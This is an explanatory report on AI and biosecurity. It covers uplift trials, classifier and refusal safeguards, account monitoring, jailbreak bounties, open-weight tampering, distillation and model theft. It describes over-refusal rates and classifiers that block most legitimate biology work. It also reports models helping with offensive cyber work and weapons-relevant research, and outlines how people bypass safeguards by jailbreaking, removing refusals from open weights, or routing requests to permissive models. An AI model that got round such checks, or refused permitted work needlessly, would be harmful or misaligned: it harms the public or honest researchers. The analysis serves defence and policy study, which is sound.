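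*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and evaluate the replies. If so, a lone attacker with a biology degree could gain more than the participants in the laboratory trial did. The evidence for this is thin. Within the trial, prior experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped, but the trial had excluded anyone with much experience.

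The newest models still have trouble making laboratory decisions on their own. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on adapting published procedures to new experiments, and the best of them, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the marks. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics work, and the two best agents met about 40% of the criteria for choosing the next experiment. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge, so they are again more useful to someone who knows enough to give the hint.

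Automation could make manual skill less of an obstacle. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, found that leading models match or exceed experts. In the same study, a model also wrote and ran a procedure on a liquid-handling robot, which successfully assembled DNA. This was only one procedure, and few lone attackers own such a robot, but an organised group might buy or rent one.

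### The dispute among biologists

Specialists who know this evidence disagree about how worried to be. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, stresses in the Hindustan Times article that producing a working virus takes much more than putting genetic material into cells. According to enikos.gr's Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks present chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but that this could change as models built for biological research improve.

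Designing a new pathogen remains difficult for those specialised models too. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that they generalise poorly to cases unlike their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. But the models are improving. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work from Stanford and the Arc Institute in which 16 AI-generated genomes produced functioning viruses. These viruses attack bacteria, and a virus that spreads among people is much harder to design.

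Much of the debate is about tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of laboratory work. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skill comes from repetition under a mentor, so better access to instructions is of limited help. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term groups together skills of very different difficulty. Manual techniques take days or weeks to learn, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years, and they think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. The trial partly supports both views. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, but hardly anyone in either group completed the core sequence.

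Olvera's companion essay, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, multiplies the chances of success at each step. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give about a 0.8% chance overall. If AI multiplied the chance at one step by 1.4, the total would rise only to 1.1%. If it did so at all seven, the total would be about 8%. Olvera's conclusion therefore depends on AI helping with only a few steps. Nobody has shown that small gains accumulate in this way, and in the trial the AI group did not complete the core sequence more often.

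Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more worried. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises what he and others told the New York Times. Esvelt, who has tested AI systems for years, found that some chatbots gave detailed answers that combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. David Relman described a chatbot that answered questions he had not thought to ask. This matters because not knowing what to ask was one of the novices' main handicaps. The companies reply that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Because Relman and Esvelt are experts, their experience shows what a model can produce but not what a novice could do with it.

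The number of attempts matters as well. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, a researcher on long-term risks, says biological attacks are rare partly because most people do not want to commit terrorism and those who do seldom have the skills. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who fears that AI would give many malicious people of average ability an easy way to kill millions, and that sooner or later one of them would use it.

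The risk of a successful attack depends on both the attackers' skill and their number. In the earlier arithmetic, 20 people who each have a 0.1% chance of success give about a 2% chance of at least one success. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.4, that chance would rise to just under 3%. If AI also encouraged 200 people to try instead of 20, it would rise to about 24%. A laboratory trial can measure only the change in each person's chance. Nobody has a good estimate of how many more people would try, so on that point the worried side is arguing more from plausibility than from data.

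### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Even a clear result from a new trial would need interpretation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a future finding of fivefold uplift would go with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which is a large increase in risk but much smaller than the uplift itself. Their record is a reason for some caution, since before the Active Site results came out, forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core sequence.

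Safeguards also take time to build. Hong and colleagues published their results about eight months after the trial began. If a government waited for a trial to show large uplift and then spent three years building a defence, the defence would be ready nearly four years after the models in the trial came into use. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, told the Hindustan Times that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now", although nobody knows how fast the technology will advance or who will exploit it first. Britain has already committed £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab, meant to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

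A country that builds defences too early wastes money, while one that builds them too late cannot recover the lost years. This is a reason to start early on slow projects that would be useful even if AI gave attackers little help, such as better detection of outbreaks, which also occur naturally. Restrictions on what a chatbot will tell biologists, by contrast, burden honest researchers from the first day, but a developer can tighten or relax them quickly and so can match them more closely to test results.

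## Safeguards on models that a developer hosts

The developer of a hosted model can check who is asking, train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers on the conversation, look for patterns in an account over weeks or months, and finally close the account or tell the police. Each safeguard uses different information, so each misses different things.

### Vetting the user

Someone who opens a chatbot account usually gives the company an email address and perhaps a payment card. The company can also estimate which country the person is connecting from and refuse service to some countries. It then knows who the person claims to be and where they appear to be, but not what they will ask. These light checks mostly stop people who don't disguise their identity or location.

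Managed access requires closer checks. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the Life Sciences Verification Program also gives working biologists access to several models with safeguards that allow more biology work.

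Before exempting users from its classifiers, Anthropic has staff check whether the users' organisation is legitimate, whether the users comply with Anthropic's policies and how well they protect their information. The last check matters because anyone who steals a vetted laboratory's account also gets its exemption.

This kind of vetting works better for organisations than for individuals. A real institute may employ someone with bad intentions, and an honest student or independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. Vetting also happens before the work begins, so it cannot cover what a user decides to do a year later.

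### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer gives the model many dangerous requests and rewards it for declining or for supplying only the safe part of an answer. The developer also includes harmless requests that sound alarming, so that the model does not refuse a nurse who asks about overdoses. The training adds almost no computation to answering a request. But the model has only the conversation to judge from, so it cannot verify that the user is a nurse.

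On straightforward tests, models refuse almost all the requests they should. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, handled 99.78% of rule-breaking requests correctly, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. It also refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.05% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, handles dangerous requests more safely than its predecessor and makes fewer needless refusals.

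A model's high score on a list of prepared requests says little about how well its safeguards will hold up against an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian user who was building malicious software. The model refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when no single request revealed the purpose. Refusals also did little to hinder the novices in the computer study by Zhang and colleagues.

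### Classifiers on requests and answers

A developer can retrain a classifier without touching the main model. Anthropic's present system grew out of a design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which one classifier screened the user's request and another screened the answer as the model produced it. Anthropic generated artificial training examples for both from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what content is allowed and forbidden. When a new threat appeared, the company could change the rules and generate new examples.

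Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the first version added 23% to the computation required and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use. The first stage of their replacement is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces internally while it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computation, so it can run on every conversation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a small language model that assesses each answer together with the question. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe, and blocks the conversation if the result is too high.

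Combining the probe with a separate classifier also makes it less likely that both will fail for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's judgements resembled a classifier's less closely than two classifiers' judgements resembled each other. However, the probe and the classifier learned from similar training data, so they may still share some blind spots.

To test the system, Anthropic offered bounties for finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most forbidden questions in a field. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A flaw counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues also ran the older design through this kind of test, so the results for the two designs are roughly comparable.

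| Measure | Older design, retested | Current design |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by testers | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk flaws found | 13 | 1 |
| High-risk flaws per million attempts | 18.7 | 5.1 |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost (older design = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |

The saving in computing is the firmest of these results. If the older design still added 23% to the computing needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%. The new design's refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the older design when Cunningham and colleagues set it up again with a newer calibration. The older design's published rate in 2025 was 0.38%, so comparing the published figures overstates the improvement.

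The evidence on robustness rests on very few events. The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the current design and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours of work. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 such flaws, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The current design is probably harder to defeat, but the test does not show by how much. No attack on it worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

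Anthropic measured those figures on the system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a month of real traffic up to January 2026. The company gave Fable 5 much broader classifiers because its assessments showed that the model could provide significant uplift to a malicious user. At launch, these classifiers blocked almost all biology requests. Blocked requests go to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but blocked out of caution. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

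On 7 August 2026 Anthropic deployed a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. Anthropic acknowledges that the model is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The safeguards on its successor, Fable 5.1, produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic says they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

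A classifier also has to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Bounty tests would not have revealed this gap, because they measure how well a classifier works, not how much of a company's traffic it covers.

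### Rare attackers and many false alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose that one conversation in a million is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of malicious conversations while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 100 million conversations, 100 are malicious. The classifier flags 99 of these and misses one. It also flags about 100,000 of the harmless conversations. The share of flags that are correct is

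true flags / all flags = 99 / (99 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%

Only about one flag in 1,000 is therefore real. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of conversations is malicious, but they show that reducing false alarms would help more than raising the catch rate. Catching every malicious conversation would add only one true flag. Halving the false alarm rate to 0.05%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's current design refuses, would remove 50,000 false flags, and about one flag in 500 would then be real.

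Reviewing the original set of flags at five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours. A company that handled 100 million conversations in a week would need about 210 full-time reviewers, and each would come across a real attacker about once every two weeks. People who find nothing wrong a thousand times in a row tend to stop looking closely. Human review therefore makes sense mainly for cases that further evidence has already made suspicious.

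The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds, so the same classifier can be good enough for blocking conversations but useless as grounds for accusing someone. If the classifier only blocks the conversation, it interrupts 100,000 innocent people to end 99 dangerous conversations early, a trade-off that many would accept. If the company reported every flagged user to the police, it would accuse about 1,000 innocent people for each real attacker.

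The average rate also understates how often some users are interrupted. If 1% of all conversations concern biology and nearly all the false alarms fall on them, an overall rate of 0.1% means that about 10% of biology conversations are interrupted. The rate would be higher still for people who work on dangerous viruses, including those developing vaccines. A researcher who loses one conversation in ten may switch to another company's model or describe the work more vaguely. Vague descriptions from honest users would make dishonest users harder to identify.

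### Watching accounts over time

Monitoring can use evidence from many conversations, and because nobody is waiting for a reply, it can also use slower, more powerful models. Anthropic uses such models as classifiers after the fact to find possible jailbreaks. OpenAI combines automated detection with human reviewers, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*.

Checking an account's history can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose that the 100 million conversations come from a million accounts with 100 conversations each, and that the 100 malicious ones belong to ten attackers. If reviewers open only accounts with at least three flags, they find all ten attackers and about 150 innocent users, so about one in 16 of the accounts they open belongs to an attacker.

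That calculation assumes that false alarms fall at random, but in practice they cluster. If 1,000 of the accounts belong to virologists and the classifier flags 5% of their conversations, about 880 virologists join the list, and attackers make up only 1% of it. If the company had already verified the virologists' laboratories, reviewers could set most of those accounts aside. Managed access can therefore help monitoring as well as biologists, provided that reviewers still check the verified accounts in some other way. The calculation may also overstate how many attackers are flagged, because somebody with a working jailbreak may trigger no flags.

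Monitoring is harder when an account does not correspond to one person. A reseller may serve many customers through one account, and a single user may open dozens of accounts. Some services keep no record of their users' conversations, so investigators have little to examine. Much of the monitoring also happens after the model has answered, which may be too late to withhold the information.

Even where records exist, it is hard to tell which accounts pose the most risk. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It reports that the patterns cast doubt on the traditional assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or breadth of techniques shows how much risk they pose. Sophistication is also no longer a reliable sign that a state is behind an attack, because individuals now use AI to run operations that recently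 required a skilled team.

### Five cases of worrying biology

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It believes it was the first private company to publish such evidence. All the users had bypassed controls meant to block access from countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic did not name the countries, institutions or specific biological agents involved.

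The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research concerned changes that would help a mosquito-borne virus spread and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but a military research institute was to host the work. Although the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, investigators looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions.

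In the second case, which also became known in May, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked such work, so all of it took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models. The company judges that the models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis, study design and ideas. The research plan was at an early stage, although the data suggested that the researcher's group probably had physical samples of the virus.

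The other three projects met much less resistance. In one, a reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The model supplied the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. In another, a researcher built a collection of venom molecules and software to design new ones. The stated purpose was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the collection also included molecules that paralyse. In the third, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic explains that its classifier let the venom and toxin work through by design, because the classifier was meant to prevent novices from obtaining known weapons of catastrophic potential.

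Monitoring linked these people's accounts to one another and to institutions. It also showed what kind of research they were doing and that several of them took steps to conceal themselves or their work. It did not show what the research was for. Anthropic describes the individuals as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm.

Hiding one's location is weak evidence of harmful intent in this case, because anyone in a country where Claude isn't offered has to do so to use it at all, even to plan a harmless experiment. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The vague progress reports are more suspicious, but a scientist might also write that way to protect unpublished results.

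The people using a model may not know what their work is for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If a modern programme worked the same way, the hostile intent would belong to officials who never used the chatbot, and even a careful reading of the scientists' conversations might not reveal it.

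Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's account because it leaves out the names. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities, since it runs such programmes. But it reports several facts that reflect badly on it, including that most of the work in three of the five cases went ahead. The cases are good evidence that scientists connected with states want these models and will evade controls to get them, but they are not evidence that anyone has used Claude to make a biological weapon.

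### Suspension and referral

A developer can close an account that it concludes is dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform in the first case and worked with partners to shut down the networks behind it. The operator returned within days and was soon using new identities. A ban also cannot take back help that the model has already given. In the same report, Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that ran without Claude.

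A developer can report a user to the authorities, who can act against the person behind the account. OpenAI may investigate a user further where biological risk is involved, and may notify the police in egregious cases. In the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a referral raises d, the chance that somebody catches the attacker after a failure. It raises d mainly for a lone attacker who uses their own name or payment card in a country with capable police, and much less for a scientist whose own government sponsors the research.

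The evidence behind a referral is also usually incomplete. Asking about a virus is not a crime, and a conversation rarely shows whether the user has a laboratory. The police may be able to find out, for instance by checking purchases, but they have limited time. If a company refers too many harmless users, the police will probably stop reading its reports.

When no arrest is possible, a government may still learn something useful from a developer's findings. Anthropic shared its findings on the first case with government authorities and other AI companies. It argues that developers now see research activity that governments do not, and that learning about it early gives governments time to respond diplomatically or politically.

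### Uneven safeguards between companies

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold between four leading models. One firm's strong safeguard protects only that firm's model. The developer of the platform in Anthropic's first case had already set it up to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, so the research continued even though the classifier worked as intended.

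Users who switch to a more permissive model do get less help if that model is less capable. The bird flu researcher had to use two weak models and, by Anthropic's assessment, got much less help than a stronger one would have given. A safeguard therefore withholds from a determined user the difference between the help the guarded model could give and the help available from the best alternative. If a rival company's model is nearly as good and poorly guarded, even an excellent classifier withholds very little. Companies can reduce the problem by warning one another about dangerous users, but a warning does not improve a weak safeguard.

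Competition may lower safety standards. If a company's chatbot blocks a tenth of honest biologists' work, they may switch to one that blocks nothing. A low rate of false alarms therefore matters for safety as well as convenience, because it makes safeguards easier for a company to keep when a rival has none.

### Skilled users and the value of delay

Sceptics argue, with plenty of evidence, that sophisticated users will always get past the safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that both human experts and attack software can consistently circumvent the safeguards on frontier systems. A skilled biologist may not need a jailbreak, because the questions look like ordinary research, as in the poxvirus, venom and toxin projects. Anthropic itself concludes that in highly technical dual-use fields a classifier cannot reliably identify intent,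 so it cannot allow beneficial uses while preventing harmful ones. A state could also pass the vetting for managed access by applying through a respectable institute. If this is right, the restrictions mostly burden honest scientists and stop only careless attackers.

People who defend these safeguards usually accept much of this but reply that most potential attackers are not states. The Singapore document also reports that developers' work on robustness has greatly increased the effort needed to break their safeguards. That effort may be more than a lone attacker can manage, even if a well-funded team could manage it easily.

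Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A professional might spot the additional errors, but the novices in the laboratory trial had trouble recognising bad advice even from models that were working normally. This protection against misuse may shrink, since the damage varied between the two jailbreaks and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that do less.

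Delay also gives defenders more chances to detect an attacker. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 2% chance that somebody identifies and stops the attacker. If half of all attempts succeed, the attacker's chance of eventual success is 98% by the earlier formula. If better safeguards cut the success rate to 1% per attempt, that chance falls to 34%, even though the safeguards can still be broken. This result depends on somebody acting on the failed attempts. A jailbreak that works once may also work for everyone who learns of it.

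The sceptics are probably right about states, at least when it comes to prevention. In Anthropic's first case, the virus research continued after a grant application was blocked, and Claude gave editorial help on its written results. But the block prompted the investigation that uncovered the platform and its dozens of users, so governments and other AI companies learned of it.

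## Models that can be downloaded or stolen

Most safeguards on a hosted model depend on every request passing through computers that the developer controls. Once the weights leave those computers, the developer can no longer suspend accounts, keep classifiers running or review conversations. If testers later discover a dangerous ability, the developer can take the model off its website, but existing copies remain, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes releasing model weights as irreversible.

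The model's trained tendency to refuse remains, but the new holder can undo it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), checks on users, limits on requests and answers, and oversight of deployment all depend on control that developers give up when they release the weights, so prevention has to start earlier, during training, and rely more on the rest of society.

Many people who use open-weight models rent access from a hosting company instead of downloading them. The company can run classifiers and close accounts much as a developer would. This restores some protection against people who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves, but those people can choose the host that checks least.

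### RAND's tests of open-weight models

Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, tested several open-weight models with colleagues. In an interview with RAND, she said the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She judged that many capable actors could do it. She didn't name the models or give scores or prices, so her account supports a general conclusion but not a ranking of the models.

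Some open-weight models often fail to refuse dangerous requests even before anyone alters them. In *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models respond to dangerous and harmless biology questions, the best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored only 47.1% for refusing the dangerous ones. No open-weight model came close to the best closed models. Altered models are also easy to find. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models without safeguards, although the non-profit behind the research found no evidence of terrorist use apart from one extremist chatbot.

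Few developers test for these problems in ways suited to open weights. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four practices in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. With filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from the data before training, so the model never learns it and someone who strips away the refusals can get less from it.

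The strongest results so far come from small language models. In 2025, researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on biological threats, covering 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

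Loss of ability in related subjects is harder to avoid, because biology is dual use. A filter that removes everything about a dangerous virus also makes the model less useful to people developing a vaccine against it. A narrower filter would avoid this but leave in most practical laboratory advice, because growing cells and diagnosing failed experiments are ordinary parts of research. The novices in the Active Site trial needed this kind of advice more than any other.

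A user can restore the missing knowledge by training the model further, which filtering made harder in the experiment but did not prevent. A user can also supply the information along with the question, for instance through a search tool, and the filtered models could still use dangerous information they received this way. Filtering therefore affects what a model can recall much more than how well it can reason about a document.

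It is also unclear how well the results carry over to the leading open-weight models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters. A larger model may infer more of the missing material from neighbouring subjects. Developers have to filter the data before training begins, so the method does nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

### Making safeguards harder to undo

Researchers have also tried to train models so that their safeguards survive later changes, a property known as tamper resistance. They usually measure it by the number of further training steps a safeguard withstands, which indicates how much an attacker has to spend. If undoing a safeguard costs $100 in computing, a method that makes this a hundred times harder raises the cost to $10,000. That would put off many lone attackers but hardly any organised groups. Only one person has to pay, because that person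 can give the altered model to everyone else.

Skill is a second obstacle, since altering a model takes some knowledge of machine learning. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that this obstacle is fragile because AI companies are building agents that can do this engineering themselves. If the agents succeed, the main way left to hinder tampering will be to make it more expensive.

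Guerra thinks it unclear whether developers will ever achieve tamper resistance, though she adds that closed models can be tampered with too. Companies also have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). One likely reason is that customers often choose open-weight models to adapt them, and a barrier that keeps an attacker from retraining a model could also hinder a hospital.

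### Delaying or withholding release

A developer that keeps a model's weights private avoids these problems unless someone steals the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that British and American government bodies have recognised restrictions on release as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to impose them. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risk and act if it grew.

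Staged release is a compromise. A developer can first offer a model as a hosted service, see how people misuse it, and publish the weights later if the results are reassuring. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of this kind, with openness tied to criteria that evaluators can test. Giving the weights to selected researchers first is riskier. Meta did this with its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted a copy on a public forum.

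A stage must also be able to change the outcome. In July 2026, British and American government testers published preliminary findings on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that the model's safeguards had failed to stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. Moonshot released the weights days after the findings were published.

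### How far open models lag behind

When one developer withholds a model, the benefit lasts until another releases something similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It measures this on an index that combines many benchmarks, where the gap averaged eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

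The true lag is probably longer. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) points out that Epoch uses a generous definition of catching up. An open model counts as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations Epoch uses to measure uncertainty. Companies also hold back some of their most capable models. Epoch's scores show how much the definition matters. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

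The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber tasks. In biology it may be shorter. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. This is a single test, and the laboratory trial showed that test scores can be a poor guide to how much a model helps novices do laboratory work.

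### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, treats this lag as time that society can use. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to proposals to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. She accepts that terrorists might use AI for catastrophic attacks but thinks permanent restriction would fail.

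Toner argues that the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls quickly, even though the best model becomes more expensive to train each year. A government can track the most advanced models by watching a few huge computing centres, but a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack. Within a couple of years, a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming computer. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

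She therefore proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between a clear forecast that a dangerous ability is coming and the time when it is widely available. Its length is roughly

buffer = warning before a closed model has the ability + lag before open models match it

If tests give six months' warning and open models follow four months after the closed one, society has ten months to prepare. Delaying open releases by a further four months would extend that to 14 months. A full year's warning, without that delay, would extend it to 16. Toner supports both earlier warning and limited delays to open releases. She wants governments and companies to use the time to build defences that will still work after the ability has spread, such as better computer security and faster detection of outbreaks.

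The main weakness of the idea is that many of these defences take years to build. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, that several threats could arrive at once, and that a new technique could suddenly improve models people already have. She claims only that adaptation is a better aim than permanent restriction, not that it will certainly prevent a catastrophe. When she wrote, she believed the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

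### Theft and copying of closed models

A thief can end the buffer without anyone noticing. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers can make theft slower and easier to notice by limiting how fast data can leave their secure systems. At one megabyte per second, copying such a model would take more than 11 days. These limits help against an intruder on the network, but less against an employee with physical access to the machines.

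Unlike a released model, a stolen one would probably go first to a state or a skilled criminal group, because few others could break into a leading AI company. Either would have good reason to keep the copy private, so a lone attacker would benefit only if it later leaked. A state could use abilities that the developer had never offered to the public. As models become better at hacking, they may also become better at stealing other models.

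Someone can copy some of a hosted model's abilities without breaking in, by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This process, called distillation, doesn't copy the classifiers around the original. If those classifiers blocked dangerous answers during the copying, few such answers will have reached the new model. General reasoning skill can still carry over, though, and the copy's owner can add the missing knowledge from elsewhere. Developers can look for distillation by monitoring accounts for large numbers of requests, but users who spread their requests over many identities are as hard to track as the resellers in Anthropic's cases.

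### Biological design tools

Biological design tools differ from the models discussed so far, which mostly work with language. They learn mainly from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict how a molecule will behave or propose new ones. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that these tools are typically open-weight and smaller than leading language models, which makes them easier to train, share and modify. A university group can build one without having the kind of staff that a large AI company employs to handle misuse.

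In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says she worries less about pharmaceutical companies' proprietary tools and data than about open-source ones, including those from universities, because companies already restrict access. Refusal training is also poorly suited to these tools. Many take in a sequence and return another sequence or a score, so there is no conversation from which to judge what the user wants.

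Filtering training data is the main safeguard available. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it, because users can retrain an open-weight model on the missing data if those data are public. UK AISI similarly found that filtering reduced the targeted ability in protein models while largely preserving others, but that further training might undo the effect. Some developers have cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish weights. The AISI result weakens that argument for small models, which cost little to retrain.

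Until recently, these tools were difficult to use, which protected against novices, but that may be changing because general AI agents can now operate some of them. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study separate from the tests that Guerra described, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could handle the first steps of using such tools, which could lower the expertise a person needs. According to mattsbiodefense (2026), in *Five Things*, the study's open-weight models were DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and GLM-5.1, and GLM-5.1 did best of all the models tested. Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, so their ability is harder to judge. In an industry paper, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum expects agents to coordinate several tools across a whole project, from planning experiments to running automated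 equipment.

Designing a working pathogen still takes far more than choosing and starting a tool. For now, these tools are probably most useful to groups and states that can build and test a design.

### What open models are good for

Open-weight models have benefits, including some for safety. Independent researchers can examine and alter them in ways they cannot with closed models. Governments, schools and small companies can use them without depending on a few firms that may raise prices, change their rules or withdraw a service.

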